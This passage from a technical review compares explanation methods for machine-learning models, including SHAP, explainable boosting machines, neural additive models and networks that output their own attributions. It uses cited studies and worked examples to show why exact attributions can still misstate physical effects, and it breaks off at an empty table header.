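Global rankings are less sensitive to sampling because they average over many predictions. *φ-Table* (2025) compared rankings based on 50, 100 or 300 explained predictions with rankings based on up to 600, and found that the smaller samples gave stable rankings. However, a larger sample cannot correct a ranking that is wrong because of how SHAP fills in missing inputs.

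### A test on models with known contributions

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) measures the total error by running post-hoc explainers on models whose true contributions are known. Each model is a sum of terms, each using one input or a small group of inputs. The value of a term is its true contribution to the prediction.

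The researchers generated 2,000 artificial formulas with 2 to 1,024 inputs, some of which had no effect. Each term in a formula combined up to three inputs. They drew the input values independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. They also trained additive models and additive neural networks on three tabular datasets (Boston house prices, COMPAS reoffending records and FICO credit applications) and a convolutional network on small images of handwritten digits.

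They tested five explainers with mostly default settings:

- KernelSHAP, with a background of 100 cluster centres
- SHAPR, a version of SHAP that estimates conditional distributions
- LIME
- MAPLE, which fits local linear models as LIME does but uses a tree ensemble to choose and weight the data
- partial dependence plots (PDP), which show the model's average output as one input varies

None of these explainers scores pairs of inputs, so when a model had a term in x₁ and x₂, the researchers compared that term's contribution with the sum of the scores for x₁ and x₂. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if two sets of contributions point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.

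| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | PDP | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, additive model | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.340 | 0.652 |
| Boston, additive network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0.431 |
| COMPAS, additive model | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.821 | 0.863 |
| COMPAS, additive network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.328 | 0.274 |
| FICO, additive model | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.795 | 0.962 |
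| FICO, additive network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.761 | 0.270 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.660 | 0.318 |

SHAP was almost exact on the tabular data and much more accurate than the other explainers on every dataset. It also had the smallest errors on the artificial formulas, but the errors of all five explainers grew with the number of inputs, the number of interactions and the number of inputs in each interaction. The explainers' trends are hard to compare because each explainer failed to run on some formulas. SHAP explained 91% of them and LIME only 39%. LIME's error seemed to fall as the number of inputs rose, but only because the larger formulas it ran on were simple.

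Carmichael and Scheirer draw too strong a conclusion about SHAP when they say that explainers which struggle with additive models should not be trusted on black boxes, which usually have more interactions. Exact interventional Shapley values would have no error on their test, because the scores in each group sum to the group's contribution minus its average, and they add the average back. SHAP's errors must therefore come from sampling, the simplified background or the software. In one formula containing log(x₁x₄) and x₄/x₁, SHAP's cosine distance reached 0.492, with the largest deviations near zero, where such terms change steeply.

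The test also suits some explainers better than others. In the copy example, it would count the conditional scores of (0.5, 0.5) as an error, because the true contributions are (1, 0). This may explain part of SHAPR's error on real data, but not its poor results on artificial formulas with independent inputs. LIME estimates a slope, which the researchers multiply by the input's value. If the true contribution is x², the slope measured close to x is about 2x, so the result is about 2x². The test is less strict about interactions, because it checks only each group's total and not how an explainer divides it.

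In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the study, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) caution that such a test can expose a poor explainer but cannot prove that a good one is faithful to every model.

### The impossibility theorem

Even an exact SHAP score may not answer the question an analyst has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider analysts who use an attribution to infer how a model responds when one input changes near its current value. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

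- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem also has two main conditions. The background must include input values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

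Suppose an analyst wants to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, using only the attribution at one point. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

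The proof shows that a model can combine any local behaviour with any SHAP score. With a single input, for example, the score is f(x) minus the average output. If the background data is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the models f = x, f = −x and f = 0 all have a score of zero at x = 0, although the first rises, the second falls and the third is flat. Changing a model far from x can produce other scores, because it changes the average output without affecting the behaviour near x.

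A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the input raises the output, and a zero score does not imply that the model ignores the input. SHAP satisfies both properties, and the theorem limits what people can infer from the resulting scores. Some summaries overstate the theorem, such as *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which describes it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

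The guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict the direction of a model's response to a change in one input, and whether the response was unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly perturbed inputs, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

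Several uses of attribution survive:

- SHAP scores still correctly divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, according to the Shapley rule.
- For linear models, most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour correctly.
- For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer.
- For larger changes, analysts can run the model repeatedly with different inputs. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the effects of interest without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply.

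The theorem also does not directly cover plots of SHAP values over many cases, because it assumes that the analyst sees the attribution at only one point. For a purely additive model, such a plot traces the shape function. But physicists who compare the sign of a single SHAP value with a derivative are making the inference that the theorem rules out.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related result by testing how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all the models in a class that make the same prediction at a point, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, meaning less able to fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited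 depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if the function's slope and curvature are small.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also states that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Their standard is demanding, since an explanation can rule out many models and still fail it if the remaining set is no less complex. But the result helps the case for transparent models, because it suggests that post-hoc explanations are most informative about models that are already fairly simple.

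### Why explainers disagree with one another

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* attributes most of the disagreement between explainers to their different baselines. For example, for the model f = x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 2), Input×Gradient uses a baseline of zero and gives scores of 1 and 2. If x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2, SHAP uses those averages as its baseline and gives scores of 1 and 0. Each method is correct for its baseline, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders.

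The study's simulations support this account. The researchers trained networks on artificial data with known additive effects and checked, for each input, whether its attributions rose and fell with its true contribution. This check ignores constant shifts, which removes much of the baseline's influence. When they standardised the inputs so that each averaged zero, most methods largely agreed. The main exceptions were plain gradients and an LRP rule that weights positive and negative contributions differently. Input×Gradient also did worse on nonlinear effects.

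Plain gradients had failed to track the inputs' contributions, but they did much better in a different test, where each method had to pick out the 10 of 20 inputs that affected the outcome. They were nearly perfect for linear effects. Shapley-based methods did best on nonlinear effects when there was plenty of training data. Methods with a single average baseline had almost matched the Shapley-based methods at tracking contributions, but did noticeably worse here. A method's success at explaining individual predictions is therefore a poor guide to how well it ranks inputs globally.

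These simulations had no correlated inputs or interactions. When inputs are correlated, the choice between interventional and conditional filling also causes disagreement, even if the inputs are standardised.

### How far better practice reduces the errors

Much of the error in SHAP scores is avoidable. TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' method for tree ensembles, does not need to sample coalitions. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) note that neural networks usually need a sampling method such as KernelSHAP. In their simulation, SHAP still ranked the two dominant inputs highest for a decision tree, a boosted tree ensemble and a neural network, but this was an easy test because the other eight inputs had much weaker effects. For any type of model with few inputs, analysts can avoid sampling by evaluating every coalition.

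Even with an exact algorithm, an analyst must choose how to treat correlated inputs, and grouping them can help. In the copy example, the scores of x₁ and x₂ sum to 1 under both kinds of filling, and also for the model g. Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores if the analyst treats each set of correlated inputs as a single player and the sets are independent of one another. The analyst no longer learns which input in a set the model uses, but this hardly matters if the inputs in the set all measure the same physical quantity.

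A background chosen for the task can make SHAP scores more stable. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compared random backgrounds with backgrounds of cases similar to the one being explained. On data from a medical clinic, similar backgrounds reduced the variability of scores from three versions of SHAP by about 36%. On data from a retail store, only one version improved significantly, by 33%.

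Lower variability does not show that the scores are more accurate, since a method that always gave the same wrong scores would have no variability. With a background of similar cases, the scores explain why one hour's energy use differs from that of similar hours rather than from the overall average, so any physical reference has to use the same comparison.

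## Additive models and networks that output their own contributions

An additive model needs no separate explainer, because each input's contribution is a term in the prediction. Some newer neural networks also output one contribution per input but let the inputs interact freely. Both designs avoid errors that post-hoc methods can add, but their attributions can still be physically wrong if the model learned the wrong function.

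### Training an additive model

An additive model has the form

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D),

where β₀ is a constant and each fᵢ is a shape function. These functions can be splines, polynomials or neural networks, as *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) explains, so each one can be highly nonlinear.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its shape functions from small decision trees. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, describe the training:

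1. The algorithm sorts the values of each input into bins.
2. It takes the inputs in turn. For each one, it fits a small tree to the model's current errors, using only that input, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the input's shape function.
3. It repeats the cycle until predictions on held-out data stop improving. The default limit is 25,000 rounds.
4. It does all this on several random subsets of the data and averages the resulting curves.

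Each tree uses only one input, so the trees for a given input add up to a step-shaped curve that a reader can plot. The algorithm can also automatically select pairs of inputs and add terms for them.

Neural additive models (NAMs) use a separate small network for each input, train all the networks together, and add up their outputs. According to *Neural Additive Models* (2020), they need 2 to 100 networks per shape function (the curve learned for one input), while accurate tree-based models needed millions of trees. *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines* (2020) warns that NAMs may overfit small datasets, and that smaller networks may fail to learn the right curves.

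Some NAMs also multiply each curve by a trainable weight. *Discovering interpretable elastoplasticity models via the neural polynomial method enabled symbolic regressions* (2023), a study of materials that deform permanently, describes ranking the inputs by these weights. The ranking works only if the curves are of similar size, because doubling a weight and halving its curve leaves every prediction unchanged.

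It is safer to read a contribution as the height of the whole term at the input's value. Averaging the absolute values of these heights over a dataset gives the term a global score. Many models also relate the sum of the terms to the prediction through a link function. With the logarithmic link common in insurance, contributions add on the log scale and have a multiplicative effect on the prediction, so a contribution of 0.1 raises the prediction by about 10.5%.

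The curves are estimates that would change with new data. Standard EBMs measure this uncertainty by retraining on resampled data. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this slow and justified only heuristically. They average the trees instead of summing them, and prove that this gives valid confidence intervals for each curve in large samples. But the proof assumes the true relationship is additive. If the true law is 2x₁ + x₁x₂, with independent inputs that average zero, a narrow interval around zero for x₂ shows only that x₂ has no effect on its own, though it still changes the effect of x₁.

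### For an additive model, SHAP gives the shape functions

Interventional SHAP fills in missing inputs from the background, so for an additive model the expected output when only the inputs in S are known is

v(S) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) over inputs in S + Σ E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)] over the other inputs.

When input i joins S, its own term changes from an average to an actual value, and all the other terms stay the same:

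v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)].

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so input i makes the same contribution in every order. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these identical contributions, and the weights sum to 1, which gives

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)].

In an additive model, the SHAP value of an input is its shape function minus that function's mean. For example, if f₂ = x₂² and x₂ is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the mean of f₂ is 1/3, so the SHAP value at x₂ = 0 is −1/3. Many additive models already centre each shape function to average zero over the training data. If the SHAP background is the same data, the built-in and post-hoc attributions are identical.

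Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove a more general version of this result. It holds even if the inputs are strongly correlated, because the derivation uses only each shape function's average. Conditional SHAP matches the shape functions only if the inputs are independent.

The identity also explains why SHAP was almost exact on the additive models that Carmichael and Scheirer tested. KernelSHAP fits a linear regression to v(S), and for an additive model v(S) is exactly linear in the indicators of which inputs are known. Sampling coalitions therefore causes no error once there are enough to determine the regression, and the only remaining sampling error comes from the background.

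Analysts have to apply SHAP before the link function. With a logarithmic link, the final prediction is a product of terms, so its SHAP values no longer match the shape functions.

Suppose a study compares attributions read directly from an additive model with SHAP values for an MLP, and finds that the additive model's attributions agree better with physics. SHAP would have given the same attributions for the additive model, so apart from numerical error in the MLP's SHAP values, the advantage must come from the function the additive model learned. That function may be better because the true law is nearly additive, because the model's restricted form reduced overfitting, or because the researchers trained the MLP badly. The same reasoning applies to any purely additive model, including the additive variant of continued-fraction networks.

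Training also determines how correlated inputs share an effect. If two thermometers always give the same reading, an EBM divides the effect almost evenly between them because it adjusts their curves alternately in small steps. Another additive model could assign the whole effect to one thermometer and predict equally well. SHAP would reproduce either division exactly. Equally accurate additive models can even have contradictory curves.

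### Pair terms and functional ANOVA

Many physical effects depend on combinations of inputs, and an additive model can represent some of them with pair terms. But part of a pair term can move into the main effects, which are the single-input shape functions, without changing any prediction. The function f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, for example, can be written in all these ways:

| Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Pair term | Contributions at (1, 1) |
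|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 0 | x₁x₂ | 2, 0, 1 |
| 2x₁ | x₂ | (x₁ − 1)x₂ | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2x₁ | −x₂ | (x₁ + 1)x₂ | 2, −1, 2 |
| 0 | 0 | x₁(x₂ + 2) | 0, 0, 3 |

The function is the same in every row, but the main effect of x₂ is absent, positive or negative depending on the row. In the last row, x₁ has no main effect either. A physicist who checked the sign of x₂'s curve would therefore be checking an arbitrary choice.

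Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) make the choice using functional ANOVA in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. This statistical method requires each pair term to average zero over either input when the other is held fixed. The pair term then contains only variation that the two main effects cannot represent.

Their algorithm applies the rule to a tree-based model by treating each pair term as a table, with the bins of one input as rows and the bins of the other as columns. It subtracts the mean of each row and adds it to the main effect of the row's input, then does the same for the columns, and repeats until every mean is zero. In the second row of the table above, the pair term (x₁ − 1)x₂ averages −x₂ over x₁. Moving this average into the main effect of x₂ cancels the x₂ there and leaves x₁x₂, as in the first row. The predictions never change, and each pass over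 the rows and columns at least halves the amount left to move.

Lengerich and colleagues found that the correction greatly changed additive models trained on real datasets, and that some corrected effects contradicted their uncorrected versions. A study that compares an EBM's main effects with physics therefore needs to state which rule it used to separate them from the pair terms.

Even with the rule, the split between main effects and the pair term depends on the data. The first row of the table is correct if both inputs average zero and are independent. If x₂ averages 1 instead, the main effect of x₁ becomes 3x₁ and the pair term becomes x₁(x₂ − 1). Two laboratories could learn the same law perfectly from different ranges of x₂ and report different main effects for x₁. A physical reference for a main effect therefore has to use the same input distribution as the model.

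Pair terms also break the simple identity with SHAP. If the inputs are independent and the terms follow functional ANOVA, then

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) + ½ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

so each input receives half of every pair term that contains it, as in the scores of 2.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1). A comparison between an EBM's main effects and SHAP values for a black box is then a comparison of different quantities. Running SHAP on the EBM as well, or reporting the pair terms of both models separately, removes this problem.

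Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which score groups of up to n inputs and so keep interactions separate. Ordinary SHAP is the case n = 1. When they plotted SHAP values against age for a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on income data, the points scattered around a curve. The scatter shrank as they raised n, which moved more of the interactions into separate terms. A random forest on the same task relied on interactions among many inputs, so its ordinary SHAP values combined many effects.

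### EBM and XGBoost on car-insurance claims

Krúpová and colleagues compared an EBM with XGBoost, a large ensemble of boosted trees, on French records of accidental damage from 2012 to 2021. They modelled how often drivers claim and how much each claim costs, using inputs such as the driver's age, years since getting a licence, claims history and the vehicle's price class.

The models were almost equally accurate. In the study's first version, the typical error in cost on unseen claims (root mean squared error) was 2,004 for the EBM with pair terms, 2,006 for XGBoost, 2,010 for the EBM without pair terms and 2,019 for a generalised linear model, the insurers' standard method. The revised version added NAMs and used a 10% sample of the claim-frequency data. In that version, the Poisson deviance (lower is better) was 0.3337 for the EBM without pair terms, 0.3338 for XGBoost and 0.3349 for the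 NAM. The NAM was significantly less accurate than all but one of the nine other models.

Krúpová and colleagues cite Bordt and von Luxburg's proof that interventional SHAP would match the shape functions of an EBM without pair terms. For three example drivers, they compared contributions read directly from the EBM with SHAP values for XGBoost. The two broadly agreed, but not completely:

| Driver | EBM prediction | XGBoost prediction |
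|---|---|---|
| Low risk, aged 50 | 0.0081 | 0.0091 |
| Medium risk, aged 29 | 0.0330 | 0.0354 |
| High risk, aged 82 | 0.1701 | 0.1282 |

For the 82-year-old, who had held a licence for 62 years, long driving experience raised XGBoost's prediction but lowered the EBM's. The EBM also had a positive pair term for experience and vehicle price, which partly offset the negative main effect. SHAP on the EBM would add only half of this pair term to the score for experience, so the score from these two terms would still be negative. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the models and not just from different definitions of a contribution. Age and driving experience are closely related, so the data probably provide little basis for dividing the effect between them.

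Partial dependence plots avoid the problem of definitions because the researchers applied the same method to both models. Among the oldest drivers, the predicted cost of a claim rose with age in the EBM but fell slightly in XGBoost, so the models had learned different relationships despite their similar accuracy.

Even for a single transparent model, the importance scores also depended on how they were calculated. Krúpová and colleagues calculated each input's importance to the EBM from the model's shape functions, and again by shuffling the input's values and measuring the loss of accuracy. The two rankings agreed, but the top two inputs were much more dominant in the scores from shuffling. An expert who supplied magnitudes as well as a ranking could agree with one set of scores and not the other.

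Krúpová and colleagues warn that an additive model's contributions are faithful to the model but may not match the true effects in the data or causal relationships. They had no known effects to compare with the curves, so they could not tell whether the EBM or XGBoost was closer to the truth about older drivers.

### Additive curves and SHAP as explanations of one network

To test whether transparency improves physical consistency, one would fit an additive model and a black box to the same scientific data, run SHAP on both, and score the results against a known effect. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) made a related comparison, but varied only the explanation and not the model being explained. They trained additive "student" models to imitate a neural network's predictions, and compared the students' curves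 with curves built from the network's SHAP values.

They measured how far the sum of the curves was from the network's output, so lower numbers are better:

| Data | Additive student (trees) | SHAP curves | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Loan risk scores | 1.74 | 4.83 | 3.85 |
| Gamma-ray telescope signals | 1.78 | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
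| Credit applications | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The students did best on every dataset, but their training minimised the error that the table reports. If the inputs were independent, averaging exact SHAP values at each input value would also give the best additive curves. The gap therefore probably comes from correlated inputs or errors in estimating SHAP. The students' advantage was smaller when Tan and colleagues used the curves to predict the real outcomes, and on the pneumonia data the SHAP curves were slightly better.

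All these scores measure agreement with the network or prediction accuracy, not agreement with physics. But the researchers also tested the students by planting known effects in the networks. They trained one network on pneumonia data with blood oxygen and breathing rate grouped into ranges by doctors' cut-offs. The student received only the original continuous values, but its curves had steps at the expected cut-offs. The researchers also confirmed that students recovered the true shapes of artificial functions. These tests show that additive curves can describe a black box well, even when the black box still makes the predictions.

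### Networks trained to output Shapley values

*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, a network that outputs one number per input and adds them up to make its prediction. It is not an additive model, because each number can depend on all the inputs. The sum alone also doesn't determine the numbers, since a network that predicts 3 from two inputs could output 2 and 1, or 0 and 3.

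ViaSHAP's training adds a penalty to the usual prediction error. At each step, the algorithm replaces a random set of inputs with baseline values and runs the network again. The new output minus the baseline prediction should equal the sum of the original contributions of the inputs it kept. The penalty is the squared difference between these two values.

Suppose the network has learned f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, with baselines of zero, and has to divide its prediction of 3 at (1, 1) between the two inputs. Keeping only x₁ gives an output of 2, and keeping only x₂ gives 0, but contributions of 2 and 0 don't sum to 3. Of the pairs that do, 2.5 and 0.5 have the smallest total squared error relative to 2 and 0, and these are the Shapley values. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network that fully minimises the penalty outputs exact Shapley values for its own predictions. Training only approaches this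 minimum, so in practice the outputs are approximate.

Across 25 public datasets, a version of ViaSHAP built from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks was about as accurate as leading methods for tabular data. Its attributions were significantly closer to the true Shapley values than FastSHAP's. FastSHAP trains a separate network to estimate the Shapley values of an existing model.

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, apply the same idea in ShapPFN. A tabular foundation model learns from many artificial datasets and can then make predictions for a new table without retraining. ShapPFN learned from 256,000 such datasets. To measure the effect of the penalty, Sena and Azevedo also trained the same architecture without it. They compared both versions' contributions with KernelSHAP on 14 datasets with few inputs, and measured prediction accuracy on a larger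 set:

| Measure | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| R² with KernelSHAP | 0.963 | 0.179 |
| Cosine similarity with KernelSHAP | 0.987 | 0.750 |
| Rank correlation with KernelSHAP | 0.954 | 0.687 |
| Prediction accuracy (ROC-AUC) | 0.848 | 0.837 |

Both versions predict by adding contributions to a base term, but the contributions were close to Shapley values only in the version with the penalty. A built-in attribution that sums to the prediction can therefore differ greatly from SHAP values for the same model.

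ShapPFN's main advantage is speed. It took 0.06 seconds per dataset on average, while KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. The geometric mean speed-up across datasets was 1,364-fold. These times exclude the extra computation needed to train with the penalty. ShapPFN predicted as accurately as a similar foundation model without built-in contributions and came close to a random forest's accuracy of 0.851, but the larger TabPFN v2 reached 0.872. In tuning, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 50 reduced accuracy from 0.829 to 0.777 and cosine similarity from 0.979 to 0.890.

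Sena and Azevedo present ShapPFN as a tool for scientists, but they score its attributions against KernelSHAP, not against physical knowledge. Alkhatib and colleagues also use Shapley values as their reference. A network that does well on these tests reproduces SHAP well, including SHAP's limitations.

### Aligned explanations

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that an explanation should be part of how a model makes its prediction. They call an explanation aligned if it meets three conditions:

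- The attributions are intrinsic to the model.
- The model constructs its prediction directly from them, through simple operations.
- They apply to features that people can fully interpret.

SHAP applied after training fails the first condition. Gradients fail the second because a network does not use them to make predictions. An additive model's contributions meet all three conditions if its inputs are interpretable.

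Lobet and Chiaromonte's own networks, called PiNets, predict with a linear formula whose coefficients change from case to case:

ŷ = a + Σ πᵢ(x) zᵢ.

Here the zᵢ are interpretable features, often the inputs themselves, and a neural network computes each coefficient πᵢ(x) from the whole input. The formula is easy to read for any one case, but the network that produces the coefficients is still a black box.

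Alignment guarantees that the coefficients produce the prediction, but many sets of coefficients can produce the same prediction. For f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, one network could use coefficients of 2 + x₂ for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while another could use 2 for x₁ and x₁ for x₂. At (1, 1), the first network gives contributions of 3 and 0, and the second gives 2 and 1. Both networks compute f exactly and both explanations are aligned, but only the second attributes any of the prediction to x₂.

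Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore also ask whether an explanation is meaningful, that is, whether it picks out what is really relevant. They tested this on artificial images of simple shapes, where they knew which pixels belonged to the target. Their score multiplies the share of relevant signal the attributions capture by the share of irrelevant signal they filter out. This comes closer to testing physical consistency than the ShapPFN comparison does, because the reference comes from outside the model, but it concerns images rather than physical laws.

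One PiNet had a simple final stage that was poorly suited to spatial patterns. It classified the images accurately, and its attributions met the definition of alignment, but they were hardly better than chance at finding the target. PiNets with a final stage that built up the coefficients as a coherent image found the targets well. Before tuning, they also did better than Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients to highlight regions of an image.

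Grad-CAM no longer did worse than PiNets once the researchers tuned the threshold for counting a pixel as important. PiNets then matched it only with extra techniques, such as averaging several networks or training a network to give stable predictions when it sees only the parts of an image it has marked as important. PiNets that had also learned from the correct attributions during training gave the best results.

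## Why an exact attribution can still be physically wrong

Linear models are the most transparent kind, because each weight is exactly how much the prediction changes per unit change in one input. But a linear model that predicts perfectly can still give an input a weight with the wrong sign.

### Two copies of one input

Suppose an outcome follows the law y = 3u, and the data contain two identical columns, x₁ = u and x₂ = u. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts (w₁ + w₂)u, so its predictions are exact whenever the weights sum to 3. The table shows three such models.

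| Weights | Prediction at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | Prediction at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| (5, −2) | 3 | 5 | 29 | 7 |

Anyone can read these weights, and the models are equally accurate on every real case. But the last one gives x₂ a negative weight, although y rises with u. The weight is faithful, since raising x₂ alone would lower this model's prediction. Interventional SHAP would not help, because it gives the same numbers as the weights at u = 1 if u averages zero. (Conditional SHAP would give 1.5 to each copy in all three models.)

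The data cannot distinguish the models because the two copies never differ, so the choice among them depends on the training method's convention. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, gives (1.5, 1.5). The lasso, which penalises absolute weights, rules out (5, −2) but leaves (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) tied. Neither penalty uses any physical information. If x₁ acts on the outcome and x₂ is a sensor that merely tracks x₁, the correct weights are (3, 0). If both columns are readings of the same temperature, only the sum of the weights, 3, has a physical meaning.

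Real inputs are rarely exact copies, but strongly correlated inputs have a similar effect. Suppose the true law is y = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ and both inputs have variance 1. At a correlation of 0.99, a model with weights (3, 0) fails to explain only 0.5% of the variance in y, and one with weights (5, −2) fails to explain 2.7%. At a correlation of 0.9, these figures rise to 5% and 29%. Shifting weight from one correlated input to the other reduces accuracy only slightly, while a large weight with the wrong sign is easy to detect unless the inputs are nearly identical. Noise and small samples make more sets of weights fit about equally well.

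### Additive models with contradictory curves

Additive models have even more freedom than linear ones because they can move whole curves between inputs. When a function of x₁ closely matches a function of x₂, which statisticians call concurvity, adding the first to x₁'s shape function and subtracting the second from x₂'s barely changes the model's predictions.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of training additive models on ten classification datasets, most of them medical. Four methods were within 0.2 percentage points of one another in average AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Their curves could still contradict each other. On the COMPAS reoffending data, three models had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%, but a greedy version of the EBM showed almost no effect of race,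 while splines and a method called FLAM showed a clear one. FLAM, which penalises jumps and so tends to produce flat curves, showed no effect of length of stay, although risk rose steeply with it in the spline model.

The training method explains much of the disagreement. Unlike a standard EBM, which shares an effect among correlated inputs, the greedy version always picks the input that reduces the error most, so it attributes little to weaker inputs that carry the same information.

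Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on data with known curves, which they made by keeping the inputs of six real datasets and generating new outcomes from fitted additive models. Each method tended to do best when the true curves came from its own kind of model. Tree-based methods learned a jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225 when the true curve was smooth. They then scored each method by its worst result across the different kinds of true curve, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. FLAM averaged 54, additive XGBoost 52, the EBM 38, splines 35 and the greedy EBM 23. The greedy EBM scored lowest even though its average AUC on the real data, 86.2%, nearly matched the best methods' 86.6%.

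A curve can also describe the data correctly and still mislead a scientist. In intensive care records, the EBM showed a sharp drop in the risk of death where a measure of lung function equals 332. Doctors usually do not take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The EBM also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. Splines smoothed over these features, and Chang and colleagues reasonably count this against them, because the features are real patterns in the data. But the patterns reflect record-keeping and treatment, so a physiologist would be wrong to read them as facts about the body.

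The problem remains in newer additive models that use neural networks. In a simulation in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, published in 2025, the outcome depends directly on three of seven inputs:

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise.

X₅ is X₃² plus a little noise, so X₃⁶ is a good substitute for X₅³. Neural additive models had a typical error of 0.528 when trained on the three correct inputs and 0.539 when X₃ replaced X₅. The results varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so accuracy is little help in choosing between the two explanations. X₃ influences the outcome only through other inputs, but a reader of the second model would see it as a direct cause.

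### First-mover bias in boosted trees

In black-box models, chance events during training can determine which of several correlated inputs gets the credit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, study this in boosted trees, where each new tree fits the errors left by earlier trees. They argue that an input used early gains an advantage over the inputs correlated with it, and that this advantage grows as the model adds trees. SHAP then correctly reports that the model relies on that input, although another training run might have favoured a different one.

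They illustrate the mechanism with an outcome y = A + noise and a second input B whose correlation with A is 0.9. If the first step of boosting uses A and removes a fraction η of its effect, the remaining error contains (1 − η)A. Using A again would reduce the squared error in proportion to (1 − η)², and using B would reduce it in proportion to 0.81(1 − η)². The reduction from A is 1.23 times as large, so the next step uses A again.

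This illustration is weaker than it looks, because A was already 1.23 times as useful as B before the first step. A ranks higher because it drives the outcome, not because it came first. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that if A and B mattered equally, this simple form of boosting would alternate between them. They attribute the bias in real models to how trees split the data, deeper trees, and random limits on which inputs each tree can use.

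Their experiments are better evidence. With five equally important inputs at a correlation of 0.9, a single model's attribution became more concentrated on one input as trees were added. When the researchers divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the scores, the concentration stayed flat.

Their remedy, DASH, averages explanations from many models:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings, allowing each tree to use only 10–50% of the inputs.
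2. Keep the models that predict nearly as well as the best one.
3. From these, select up to 30 that differ most in how they use the inputs.
4. Calculate SHAP values for each selected model and average them.

Caraker and colleagues repeated each method 50 times and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the importance rankings. They compared DASH with the best of 30 tuned models and with a simpler average over 30 models that differed only in their random seeds.

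| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
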